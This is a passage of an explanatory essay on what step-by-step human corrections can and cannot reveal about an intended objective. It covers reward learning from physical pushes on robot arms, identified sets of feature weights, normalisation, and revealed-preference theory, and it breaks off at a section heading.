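# What step-by-step human corrections can and cannot reveal about an intended objective

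## Corrections, objectives and the meaning of identification

Learning from corrections is a way of teaching a machine what a person wants. The person watches the machine work and steps in when it goes wrong, and the machine treats each intervention as evidence about the person's goal. Roboticists use this method to adjust how robot arms and other manipulators behave. Writing and coding assistants built on language models collect similar evidence whenever a user edits a draft. But a correction shows what the person did in one situation, and many different goals could have led to it. Working out which goals those are is a problem of identification, the branch of econometrics concerned with what a given kind of data could reveal even with an unlimited amount of it.

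### A push with several explanations

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup along the edge of a table, where a laptop sits, and a person pushes the arm toward the middle. The person may have been protecting the laptop from a spill, but the push also moved the cup away from the edge, where it might have fallen. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes nearly the same scene and adds two more possible explanations, because dragging an arm clear of a laptop also lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner can fit the push with any of these explanations and still pick the wrong one.

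The overseer is the person or group that watches and corrects the machine, which is called the agent. A correction is any change the overseer makes to what the agent did or was about to do. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here the arm's positions and the motor commands that move it between them. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its distance from the laptop. An objective, or reward function, scores outcomes or actions, and the intended objective is the one the overseer wants the agent to pursue.

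Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, assemble these pieces for an arm that lowers a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. They write the score of a trajectory ξ as

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along the trajectory and θ lists the weight on each feature. The robot can compute the features, but only the human knows the weights. When the human pushes, the robot bends its planned route smoothly around the point of contact and takes the result as the trajectory the human intended. It then assumes that this trajectory scores higher than the original one and shifts its estimate of θ to match. People push imprecisely, however. Someone who moves the mug closer to the table may tilt it by accident, and a robot that treats every change as deliberate will learn a preference about tilt that nobody holds.

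Corrections take other forms besides pushes. In a takeover, the overseer seizes the controls, steers for a while and hands control back. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) learns from such takeovers. An overseer can also stop the agent. Corrections to a writing assistant are usually text edits, which *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, hired annotators choose the better of two outputs.

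Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat human signals such as comparisons, stops and pushes as choices from a set of alternatives, which may never be recorded. An annotator's choice set is the two outputs on the screen. A person who can stop a robot chooses between stopping it and letting it carry on, so a stop implies that standing still from then on scores at least as high as the rest of the plan. The choice set for a push contains every other push the person could have made. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner has to guess a choice set it cannot observe, and that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

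On the most cautious reading, a correction shows only that the new behaviour is at least as good as the behaviour it replaced. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) adopts this reading for 876 corrections from 120 people, treating each corrected motion as an acceptable recovery but not necessarily the best one available. When people step in is also informative. Misra and colleagues interpret corrections to text with the same caution, since a user may improve a poor draft only partway.

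### More data, or different data

After a single push the agent cannot tell the laptop from the edge, and there are two possible reasons.

One is that it has seen too few pushes. Hands are unsteady, so one push may tilt the cup left and the next may tilt it right. Over several hundred pushes, these tilts cancel out and the movement away from the laptop remains. More data of the same kind solves this problem.

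But suppose the laptop never moves and every push goes straight toward the middle of the table. Each push then increases the cup's distance from the laptop and from the edge by the same amount. Two objectives are observationally equivalent if they would produce the same data, no matter how much was collected from the same source. "Keep away from the laptop" and "keep away from the edge" are observationally equivalent here, and only a different source of data can distinguish them.

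Econometricians separate these two problems with a thought experiment. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, starts from what one could know from unlimited data of the type at hand, and asks whether that would determine the quantity of interest. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, likewise supposes that the researcher knows the whole distribution the data come from. This removes sampling error, so any remaining doubt is a failure of identification. Lewbel adds that identification logically comes before estimation, because no estimator will converge on a quantity that the data could never determine.

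Ngui and colleagues produced an example of this with robot data. They placed a cup beside a laptop, made the laptop the only thing to avoid, and trained four models on traces in which the arm moves from the danger zone to somewhere clear of it. None of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. All four assigned a high cost to the area where both objects had stood. The researchers then held the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop out of its way instead. With this data, one model, which uses a hand-built description of the arm's position relative to each object, learned a cost close to the true one. The other three still failed, two of them by spreading the cost over too wide an area. The new data therefore made it possible to learn the right objective but did not guarantee that a model would learn it. The researchers generated the traces themselves, and ordinary users might supply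 messier ones.

### The identified set

The identified set, which machine-learning papers also call the feasible set, contains every objective consistent with the data and the assumptions. The objective is point identified if this set has one member, up to harmless relabelling, and partially identified if several remain.

Partial identification can still be informative. Lewbel's example is a survey that records only the share of each household's budget spent on food. If the average food share is 30%, the average clothing share must lie between zero and 70%, because budget shares cannot be negative and must sum to one. Surveying a million more households would make the food estimate more precise but leave the clothing interval about as wide. Even so, the food data alone rule out an average clothing share of 80%.

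The set depends on the assumptions as much as on the data. Molinari recommends starting with the data alone, then adding assumptions in steps and reporting how far each one shrinks the set. The goal is to show which conclusions rest on evidence and which on assumptions, though the process may also end in point identification. The remedy that Losey and colleagues propose for accidental tilts relies on such an assumption. Their robot assumes that a person means to change only one feature at a time, so it updates only the weight on the feature that best explains the push. The assumption is sensible and reduces unintended learning. In the cup example, though, the robot has to credit either the laptop or the edge even when the push favours neither, so any resulting certainty comes from the assumption rather than the push.

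### When the data settle a question

The data are enough to answer a question only if the answer is the same for every objective in the identified set. This test concerns what someone wants to use the objective for, rather than the objective itself, which may never be point identified.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the test a mathematical form. They represent a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. If R\* is the true reward function, the learner observes f(R\*), and with enough data it settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). It could settle on any such R′. The function f therefore sorts all reward functions into groups whose members generate identical data, and Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition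 of f. An application is a second function, g, which returns whatever the user wants to compute, such as the best policy in some environment. It sorts the reward functions too, this time into groups that are interchangeable for the user's purpose. The data suffice for the application when, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The partition of the data source must refine the partition of the application, which means that each group in the first must fit entirely inside one group in the second.

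Four candidate objectives for the cup-carrying arm illustrate this. The data source is the push an overseer would give the arm if it were travelling along the table's edge. The applications are choosing a route across the same table and choosing one after someone has moved the laptop to the middle.

| Candidate objective | Push (data source) | Best route, same table | Best route, laptop in the middle |
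|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Toward the middle | Through the middle | Along the edge |
| The same, with every score doubled | Toward the middle | Through the middle | Along the edge |
| Keep away from the edge | Toward the middle | Through the middle | Through the middle, over the laptop |
| Take the shortest route | None | Along the edge | Along the edge |

The pushes distinguish the shortest-route objective from the first three, but do not distinguish those three from one another. On the same table, the first three objectives also call for the same routes, so the pushes are all the agent needs there. Once the laptop moves, avoiding the edge calls for a different route from avoiding the laptop, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them because the pushes were the same for both objectives. No algorithm can resolve this ambiguity from the pushes alone, because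 anything it computes from them is at least as ambiguous, as Skalse and colleagues prove in general. Corrections at the rearranged table would help, because an overseer who cares about the laptop would push an arm in the middle back toward the edge, while an overseer who fears the edge would leave it alone.

All of this assumes that f correctly describes how the overseer behaves. If it does not, the learner sorts objectives into the wrong groups.

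### Normalisation

Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of trajectories, so an overseer who always picks the higher-scoring option behaves identically under the objectives in the first two rows of the table. To remove such duplicates, researchers adopt a normalisation, a convention that picks one member from each class of equivalent objectives. They might require the weight vector to have length one, or fix the value of one option at zero.

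Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, proves that a proper normalisation neither shrinks nor enlarges the identified set for any question about the original unknowns. It can still mislead readers who mistake the convention for a finding. Gao gives the example of a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. The percentages differ only because each scale puts zero at a different temperature. Similarly, a route that scores 3 looks 50% better than one that scores 2, but adding 8 to both scores reduces the difference to 10% without changing the ranking. If corrections reveal only rankings, they cannot support a claim that an agent's new behaviour is "50% better", because the percentage depends on where zero is set.

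Gao generalises this to counterfactuals, which are questions about behaviour or value under unobserved conditions. The data can determine a counterfactual, whatever the truth is, only if its answer is the same for all members of each equivalence class. In a standard model of yes-or-no choices, the probability of each choice meets this condition, and so does the ratio of two feature weights. For the arm, such a ratio gives how much clearance from the edge is worth a centimetre of clearance from the laptop. Neither the absolute level of utility nor percentage changes in it meet the condition.

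A convention that is harmless for one question can change the answer to another. Lewbel describes a survey that asks people whether they would pay more than a stated price for a product. The hidden quantity in that model is the amount of money each person is willing to pay. The stated price already fixes its unit, so rescaling it for convenience would misreport that amount.

Gao's condition and the one from Skalse and colleagues both require a question to have the same answer throughout each class, but Gao's is weaker. Skalse and colleagues group objectives by the data they generate, so if all the objectives in each group give the same answer, the data are sufficient to determine it. Gao's classes can be smaller, because two configurations belong together only if exchanging them preserves every assumption of the model as well as the data. Having the same answer throughout each of Gao's classes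 is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a question that meets this condition may still be unanswerable from the data for reasons unrelated to normalisation.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

An agent can act correctly even when there is much it doesn't know about the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who wants a reward function just to compute the best policy only needs it to have the same best policies as the true one. Some differences between objectives never affect behaviour in a given environment. Potential shaping, which adds terms to the reward that cancel along every path, is the best-known example. Other differences are harmless only for a particular use. If someone bolts the laptop to its place by the edge and the arm never works at another table, avoiding the laptop and avoiding the edge always lead to the same action, so nobody needs to find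 out which one the overseer meant.

Bahety and colleagues describe a robot that knocks a mug against a coffee machine while setting it down, until a person takes over and steers the mug clear. The exact motion suits that one arrangement of mug and machine. The intention, which is to keep some clearance while moving toward the tray, carries over to other arrangements, but the recorded motion does not show which of its properties mattered. The researchers therefore also ask the person to describe the problem in words. A robot could safely copy the motion if it only ever faced this machine in this position, but most robots will have to work in other settings, where they also need information about the motion's purpose.

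## What one correction rules out, and what a series rules out

When a person pushes the robot arm onto a better trajectory, the push puts a condition on the weights in that person's objective. Call the robot's planned trajectory ξ_R and the corrected one ξ_H. If the objective is a weighted sum of features, saying that ξ_H is at least as good means that θ · Φ(ξ_H) ≥ θ · Φ(ξ_R). Moving everything to one side gives

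θ · ΔΦ ≥ 0, where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R).

The robot can compute ΔΦ, the change in each feature, so θ is the only unknown. Each possible θ is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the inequality holds only on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. One correction therefore rules out half of the space, where the weights do not fit the push. Jeon and colleagues describe a choice between two trajectories in the same way.

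### One push at the edge of the table

Suppose the arm's objective has three features: the cup's distance from the laptop, its distance from the table's edge, and the shortness of its path. An inward push, toward the middle of the table, takes the cup 0.3 farther from the laptop and 0.25 farther from the edge, and makes the path 0.2 longer. A longer path counts against a trajectory, so ΔΦ = (0.3, 0.25, −0.2). Writing the three weights as w_L, w_E and w_P, the push requires

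0.3 w_L + 0.25 w_E − 0.2 w_P ≥ 0.

The robot started with the weights (0, 0, 1), which reward only a short path. The push lowers the score by 0.2 under these weights, so it rules them out. Any real improvement rules out the robot's current weights in the same way, because the planner had already chosen the best trajectory it could find under them.

Two simple explanations are still consistent with the correction. The weights (1, 0, 1), which value distance from the laptop and a short path equally, give the corrected trajectory a gain of 0.1. The weights (0, 1, 1), which value distance from the edge instead of the laptop, give it a gain of 0.05. The larger gain is no reason to favour the laptop explanation, because the inequality only requires that the score does not fall.

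A push tells us nothing about a feature it leaves unchanged, because that feature's weight drops out of the inequality. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid world where a person chooses between two routes to a goal, one of which crosses a rug. Choosing the other route rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it doesn't show how much the person values reaching the goal, because both routes end there.

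### Better than before, or the best available

The inequality above reads a correction cautiously, as what Jeon and colleagues call an improvement. A stronger reading assumes the person chose the best of all the pushes they could have made, so each push they didn't choose gives another inequality.

Suppose the person could also have moved the cup 0.1 away from the laptop and 0.4 away from the edge, for the same extra path length of 0.2. Choosing the inward push over this alternative implies that

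0.2 w_L − 0.15 w_E ≥ 0,

so the laptop's weight must be at least three quarters of the edge's weight. That excludes the edge-only weights (0, 1, 1), which the weaker reading could not do. The extra information comes from an assumption about what the person considered, however. Someone who simply pushed in the most comfortable direction never weighed the alternative, and the additional inequality would then be false. The rest of the cup example uses the weaker reading.

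### What a second push adds

Now suppose someone moves the laptop toward the middle of the table, and the person pushes the arm away from the laptop and toward the edge. The cup ends up 0.2 farther from the laptop and 0.1 nearer the edge, on a path 0.1 longer, so ΔΦ = (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). The table gives the change in score that each push produces under several sets of weights, and a negative change rules those weights out.

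| Weights (laptop, edge, short path) | Inward push | Outward push | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.1 | No |
| (0, 1, 1) | +0.05 | −0.2 | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | +0.1 | +0.1 | Yes |
| (0.7, 0.3, 1) | +0.085 | +0.01 | Yes |
| (3, 4, 1) | +1.7 | +0.1 | Yes |
| (2, −1, 1) | +0.15 | +0.4 | Yes |

The outward push rules out the edge-only explanation. Together, the two pushes also show that the laptop matters. If the person prefers shorter paths, w_P is positive and the weights can be rescaled so that w_P = 1. The two conditions are then 0.3 w_L + 0.25 w_E ≥ 0.2 and 0.2 w_L − 0.1 w_E ≥ 0.1. Multiplying the second by 2.5 and adding it to the first cancels w_E and leaves 0.8 w_L ≥ 0.45. The laptop's weight is therefore at least 0.56 times the path's weight, regardless of the edge's weight.

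The pushes reveal very little about how the person values the edge itself. The person may ignore it, as in (1, 0, 1), care about it more than about the laptop, as in (3, 4, 1), or even like having the cup near it, as in (2, −1, 1).

Each correction restricts the weights to a half-space, and the weights that fit the whole series lie where the half-spaces overlap. This region is a cone with its tip at the origin. If θ satisfies every inequality, so does any positive multiple of θ, so no number of such corrections can determine the scale of the weights. The tip, (0, 0, 0), also satisfies every inequality, because all trajectories score the same under those weights. A learner can exclude it by assuming that each correction strictly raised the score.

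Repeating the inward push rules out no more weights, since it gives the same inequality. A push is also redundant if its feature change is a sum of positive multiples of earlier changes, because its inequality then follows from theirs. Any other push rules out at least some of the remaining weights.

A long series of different pushes can still leave the main question open. If many inward pushes differ in strength and route but always change laptop distance and edge distance in the ratio 0.3 to 0.25, the weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1.2, 1) give every push the same score, because 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. The two sets of weights are observationally equivalent on such data, and only a correction that breaks the ratio, such as the outward push, can separate them.

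The cone contains the person's real weights only if the features include everything the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that even methods that track their own uncertainty only estimate which candidate objective is right and don't check whether any of them is.

### From a set of weights to a single estimate

A robot in the middle of a task needs one set of weights to plan with, so most methods choose a point rather than keep the whole cone. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, derived a rule that is fast enough to run while the person is still pushing:

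new θ = old θ + α ΔΦ

The step size α controls how far each push moves the estimate. A feature's weight goes up if its total is higher along the corrected trajectory and down if it is lower.

The derivation starts by assuming that people usually, though not always, choose corrections that score well under their own objective. After some approximation, the most probable weights are those that maximise

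θ · (sum of all ΔΦ so far) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α,

where θ₀ is the robot's starting guess. The first term is the total gain in score from the person's corrections. On its own it has no maximum unless the changes cancel out, because doubling a θ that gives a positive gain doubles the gain. The second term penalises distance from the starting guess and keeps the answer finite. The corrections therefore supply a direction, while the size of the learned weights comes from the starting guess and from α, both of which the designer chooses.

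In the cup example, with α = 1 and starting weights of (0, 0, 1), the inward push gives

(0, 0, 1) + (0.3, 0.25, −0.2) = (0.3, 0.25, 0.8).

The update gives both explanations almost equal credit. The new weights do not satisfy the inequality that the push imposed, since 0.09 + 0.0625 − 0.16 = −0.0075, so the robot would still score its original route slightly above the one the person pushed it onto. This happens because the rule takes a limited step toward weights that fit the push, without checking whether it reaches them.

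If the outward push follows, the estimate becomes (0.5, 0.15, 0.7), which fits both pushes. It is one point in the cone, and the data don't make it more likely than (1, 0, 1) to be what the person meant.

A second identical inward push leaves the cone unchanged but moves the estimate from (0.3, 0.25, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.6). If the arm went back to its original route every time, the sixth inward push would make the weight on path length negative, and the robot would start to favour long routes for their own sake. Real robots replan after each push, so the feature changes differ from one push to the next. In their simulations, Losey and colleagues also hold the weight on path length fixed, so it cannot become negative. But a learned weight that grows with every push depends on how often the person had to intervene as well as on what they want.

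The feature change, ΔΦ, involves some guesswork because it depends on how the robot bends its planned route around the point of contact. Bajcsy and colleagues spread the bend along the route with a formula based on acceleration, while later work by Losey and colleagues uses one based on velocity. The same push therefore produces a different ΔΦ under each formula, and so a different boundary between the weights that fit the correction and those that do not.

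Bajcsy and colleagues tested their rule with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. In separate tasks, participants had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. They compared this learning robot with one that gave way when pushed and then returned to its original plan. Participants used less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot, and it followed the desired trajectory more closely. This is good evidence that pushes can teach an objective during a task, but much weaker evidence that the robot can pick the right explanation for a push, because each task had only path length and one other feature. The laptop task, for example, had no edge feature that the robot could credit by mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues expect that robots with more features will have to work out what the person is correcting, and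 that this will probably require actively seeking information.

### Updating one feature at a time

In a 2018 paper, members of the same group proposed the remedy for accidental tilts, which is to credit a single feature per push. The Center for Human-Compatible AI describes the paper in a notice, *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

Ideally, the robot would compute how changing each weight would alter its best trajectory, then find the weight whose effect looks most like the push. Losey and colleagues explain that this takes too long in real time, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates the weight of whichever feature changed most.

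The inward push changed laptop distance by 0.3 and edge distance by 0.25, so the robot updates only the laptop's weight and arrives at (0.3, 0, 1). If the person cares about the laptop and not the edge, this is better than updating both weights. But the robot chose the laptop because 0.3 is larger than 0.25, and both numbers depend on units the designer chose. If the designer had measured edge distance in units that turned 0.25 into 0.35, the robot would have updated the edge's weight instead. Rescaling a feature doesn't change which objectives fit the push, as long as its weight is adjusted to compensate, but here it changes which explanation the robot learns. Losey and colleagues try to limit the problem by scaling all features to be equally sensitive.

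They compared the two rules in a simulation where a person wants a cup carried closer to the table and has no preference about its distance from their own body. When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, the rules performed identically. When the corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup toward the person's body, the robot that updated every weight at once learned a false preference about the cup's distance from the body, which the person then had to undo. The person had to correct that robot at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time.

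The results with twelve real participants were more mixed. In one task, the robot began with wrong weights for both the cup's angle and its height above the table, and updating one feature at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the true ones. In the other task, only the height weight was wrong. The one-feature rule did better on the angle, which was already right, but significantly worse on the height, which participants were trying to teach. Across both tasks, the rule moved weights in the wrong direction less often, but it did not reduce the time or force people put into corrections.

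Surprisingly, the rule performed poorly on height in the task where only one feature needed correcting, the case its assumption describes. This may be because a push meant to lower the cup sometimes changed its tilt more than its height, so the robot attributed the push to tilt and ignored the lowering. Losey and colleagues say only that it is not yet clear whether the rule is the better choice for simple tasks.

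### Corrections that only make sense together

Both rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where that goes wrong. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag until the person pushes the other arm to match.

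Suppose, for example, that a push on one arm improves progress toward the goal by 0.3 but worsens the bag's shape by 0.4, and that the matching push on the other arm improves progress by 0.3 and shape by 0.4. The person cares equally about progress and shape, so the true weights are (1, 1). Under these weights, the first push lowers the score by 0.1. A learner that assumes this push is an improvement by itself will rule out the true weights, and later corrections cannot restore them, because each new inequality can only remove weights from the set.

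Waiting until the person has finished avoids this error but discards the evidence that they worked to restore the shape. From start to finish, progress has improved by 0.6 and the shape has not changed. The true weights fit this result, but so do the weights (1, 0), which place no value on the bag.

Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence. For each candidate objective, they add up the scores of all the intermediate trajectories, giving more weight to recent ones, and subtract a penalty for the force used. They then compare this total with the best total possible under that objective with the same number of pushes. If a person with that objective could have done much better, the objective is probably wrong. Someone who cared only about progress would have had no reason to restore the bag's shape, so the sequence is evidence against (1, 0). Finding the best possible sequence is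 slow because the computer has to choose both when and how to push, so the researchers do this in advance for a range of candidate objectives. The robot then has only simple calculations to do during the task.

They tested the method with nine people and two real robot arms, collecting five rounds of corrections from each person. The robot had to identify the right objective out of three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence, 53% when it looked only at the final trajectory, and 31% when it treated each push independently. Random guessing would have succeeded about 33% of the time, so treating the pushes independently was of no use here. In a separate online study with 15 participants, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence when there was only one simulated robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two.

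These large differences strongly support reading linked corrections together. However, choosing among three objectives is much easier than locating a point in a cone. The researchers also chose the correct objective themselves and demonstrated it to participants, so participants may have corrected the robot more consistently than people acting on their own preferences would.

### Corrections that give only a direction

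People often know which way a robot should move without knowing how far. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses only the direction of a correction. It assumes that a small enough step in that direction would improve the robot's motion. This can hold even if the person pushes much too hard, whereas a method that also used the size of the push would treat the overshoot as intended. Overshooting becomes more likely as the robot's motion improves, because only smaller and smaller pushes still help.

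Each direction still gives one linear inequality, but the boundary now passes through the robot's current weights. The planned motion is optimal under those weights, so a tiny step in any direction leaves its score almost unchanged. Jin and colleagues place each new guess at the centre of a large ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. This guarantees that every valid correction removes a substantial share of the region's volume.

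Their method also fixes the scale of the weights. The robot's objective includes a penalty for missing its target at the end, and the weight on this penalty is known in advance rather than learned. The other weights are measured against it, so doubling them changes how much they matter relative to reaching the target. The directions of the corrections could not fix the scale alone. The method also has to assume that the person wants the robot to reach the target and scores a miss the way the designer specified.

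In a simulated pendulum task with known weights, the directional method converged on the true values. Jin and colleagues also tested Bajcsy and colleagues' additive rule with corrections of three sizes. With the middle size, the rule settled on the wrong weights even though the pendulum's motion converged on the desired one. Jin and colleagues suggest that both sets of weights produce the same trajectory. If so, an observer who saw only the final motion could not have told that the robot had learned the wrong objective.

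Seventeen volunteers then pressed arrow keys to teach a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle. They needed 3.66 corrections on average with the directional method and 11.21 with the additive rule, and the gap was similar for a simulated drone. Part of this gap may come from the interface, which, for the additive rule, set the size of each correction by how long the key was held. A round counted as a success if the robot completed the task, so the study measured how quickly people obtained good behaviour rather than whether the robot found their objective. In one participant's round, for example, the arm succeeded after three key presses even though two of its five weights were still at their starting values to two decimal places.

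A shrinking volume can also make the weights seem more certain than they are. A region can have almost no volume and still be long, with very different weights at its two ends. If every correction changes laptop distance and edge distance in the same ratio, the region gets thinner each time but never shorter in the direction that trades the laptop against the edge.

### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

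A person can change that ratio by moving the laptop instead of the arm. Suppose the person slides the laptop 0.3 farther from the arm's route, and the arm repeats that route. Edge distance and path length stay the same, so ΔΦ = (0.3, 0, 0) and the inequality reduces to 0.3 w_L ≥ 0. The edge-only weights (0, 1, 1) give a change of zero, which still satisfies the inequality. They are ruled out only if the robot assumes that people don't rearrange a table for no reason. Under that assumption, this single edit shows that the laptop matters, but not how much, or whether the edge matters too.

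Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET, builds on this idea. It trains a neural network to learn a new feature from traces in which either the robot or an object moves, rather than weighting a fixed list of features. In their test with a cup beside the laptop, only one of the four models learned to avoid the laptop but not the cup, and only after training on traces in which the laptop moved.

Much of the successful model's advantage comes from its design. It uses relative positions, so moving the laptop left looks the same to it as moving the robot's hand right, and it can learn from both kinds of trace in the same way. An older model that FERRET extends had too little information about the scene to learn from the edits. The other two models represent the scene as a network of connected objects. Ngui and colleagues note that they can mix any object's geometry into the learned feature, which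 makes them less robust.

That weakness points to a limit of scene edits, which remove the ambiguity about the robot's motion but can introduce a new one about the relations between objects. Ngui and colleagues argue that with the robot's motion fixed, only the moved object can explain the edit. But moving a laptop also changes its distance from everything else on the table. A person might have moved it to protect it from the cup next to it, for reasons unrelated to the robot's route.

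No model was best at everything. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The two network-based models came close to zero error for the closed cup, when the robot had nothing to avoid.

The evidence is still preliminary. Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves, ran only five random seeds for each number of traces, and tested the method against preferences they had specified in advance. They have not yet run a user study of when people would naturally move the laptop and when they would push the arm.

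## What revealed-preference theory says about finite sets of choices

The cup example yields a cone of weights only because the learner assumes that the objective is a weighted sum of known features. Revealed-preference theory, a branch of economics, studies how much choices can reveal about preferences without assuming such a formula. It starts from an idea Paul Samuelson published in 1938, that someone who chooses A when B was available shows that they consider A at least as good as B. Later economists worked out when a series of choices is consistent with a single preference, and how precisely such a series can identify that preference.

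### The no-cycle test

Suppose a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost the same or less. By Samuelson's reasoning, x is at least as good as y to the shopper. If y was strictly cheaper, x must be strictly better, since the shopper could have bought y and spent the change on a little more of everything. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of baskets in which each is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first.

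Anyone who maximises a utility function, which scores baskets, passes this test, because no basket can score higher than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP fits some well-behaved utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof that builds the function from the data. For each purchase t, with basket x_t and prices p_t, they construct a score u_t and a positive number λ_t such that

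u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t)

for every other purchase s. The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t) across all the purchases. A computer can check whether suitable numbers exist by solving a set of linear inequalities.

Corrections have no prices, but in 1966 Marcel Richter gave a similar no-cycle condition that applies to options of any kind. Suppose the cup-carrying arm can travel along the table's edge, through the middle, or beside the wall. The overseer moves it from the edge to the middle on Monday, and from the middle to the wall on Tuesday. Scores of 1 for the edge, 2 for the middle and 3 for the wall fit both corrections. If the overseer then moves it from the wall to the edge on Wednesday, no scores fit all three corrections, because the edge would have to score higher than the wall, the wall higher than the middle, and the middle higher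 than the edge.

The corrections contradict each other only if each one is read as a strict improvement. Otherwise, equal scores for all three routes would fit all the corrections. Afriat's theorem needs a similar assumption, that shoppers always want a little more of something. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, a constant utility function fits any set of purchases.

### What a pass is worth

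A cycle may mean that the overseer made a mistake or changed their mind. It may also mean that someone moved the laptop on Wednesday. In that case, "the edge route with the laptop beside it" and "the edge route with the laptop elsewhere" are different options, and the cycle disappears. But a learner that describes options in enough detail can make every cycle disappear this way, because no option comes up twice.

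Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible purchases that would satisfy GARP. In their example with two shopping trips and two goods, the share is about 82%, and a third good raises it to about 95%. They prove that for a fixed number of trips, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A cycle occurs only if the shopper concentrates spending on goods with particular price changes, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it too thinly for that. The theorem is about budgets, but a robot trajectory with hundreds of positions is also a high-dimensional option. A record of corrections without cycles is therefore weak evidence that the overseer has one stable objective.

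Economists can measure how badly a set of purchases fails the test. The critical cost efficiency index equals one when the data satisfy GARP and falls as the contradictions waste more money. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses Afriat's theorem and this index to check choices for consistency without a list of right answers. The index depends on prices, so it does not apply directly to corrections.

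Even a demanding test would show only that some utility function fits, not which one. The scores 1, 2 and 100 fit Monday's and Tuesday's corrections as well as 1, 2 and 3 do, and a fourth route that never came up could go anywhere in the ranking. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that if the data do not show that one option is at least as good as another, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, some preference that fits the data ranks the second above the first.

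### When more choices do not bring the estimate closer

A learner who fits more and more choices can fail to get close to the true preferences, even when infinitely many choices would identify them. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert show this in *Preference Identification* (2017). They give conditions that prevent the failure in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017), which *Econometrica* published in 2021.

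One of their examples also applies to the robot arm. Suppose the overseer cares only about the cup's clearance from the laptop, which ranges from 0 to 1 metre, and always prefers more. An experimenter offers pairs of clearances, none below 5 centimetres, and the overseer picks the larger each time. A learner could fit these answers with a score that falls from 1 at contact to 0 at 4 centimetres, then rises steadily back to 1 at a full metre. This score ranks every tested pair correctly, but it is as high for touching the laptop as for staying a metre away. Testing smaller clearances does not help, because the learner can always move the dip below the smallest one tested.

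Answers for infinitely many clearances, packed arbitrarily close to every point in the range, would rule out the dip. Continuity, the assumption that a tiny change in an option cannot make its ranking jump, would then determine the whole preference. A finite set of answers always leaves gaps where the score can change direction. In the working paper, Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever the person truly prefers, a learner can fit every finite batch of choices perfectly even with continuous preferences that approach complete indifference between all options.

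Part of the remedy is to restrict which preferences the learner may consider. Chambers and colleagues require them to be locally strict, which means that whenever one option is at least as good as another, slight changes to the two can make the first strictly better. This rules out broad regions of indifference. The set of candidates must also be closed, which means that it contains the limit of any converging sequence of candidates. The set of all locally strict preferences is not closed. As the dip moves toward zero, the preferences converge to one that treats contact as at least as good as every other clearance, and this limit is not locally strict.

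Monotonicity is a practical way to obtain both properties. The learner assumes in advance that more of something is better, so it immediately rejects the score with the dip. This is safe for choices between sums of money. For robot trajectories, someone would have to say beforehand which features are good, and that is part of what the corrections are supposed to teach.

The options in the experiment must also be dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter must eventually ask about every pair of them. When all these conditions hold, along with some technical ones on the space of options, any sequence of preferences that fits the growing data converges to the same limit. If the person's true preference is one of the candidates, that preference is the limit. A version of the result covers people who make mistakes, provided that they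 choose the better option more often than not and that the pairs are drawn independently at random from the whole range of options.

### Why utility is harder to recover than the order

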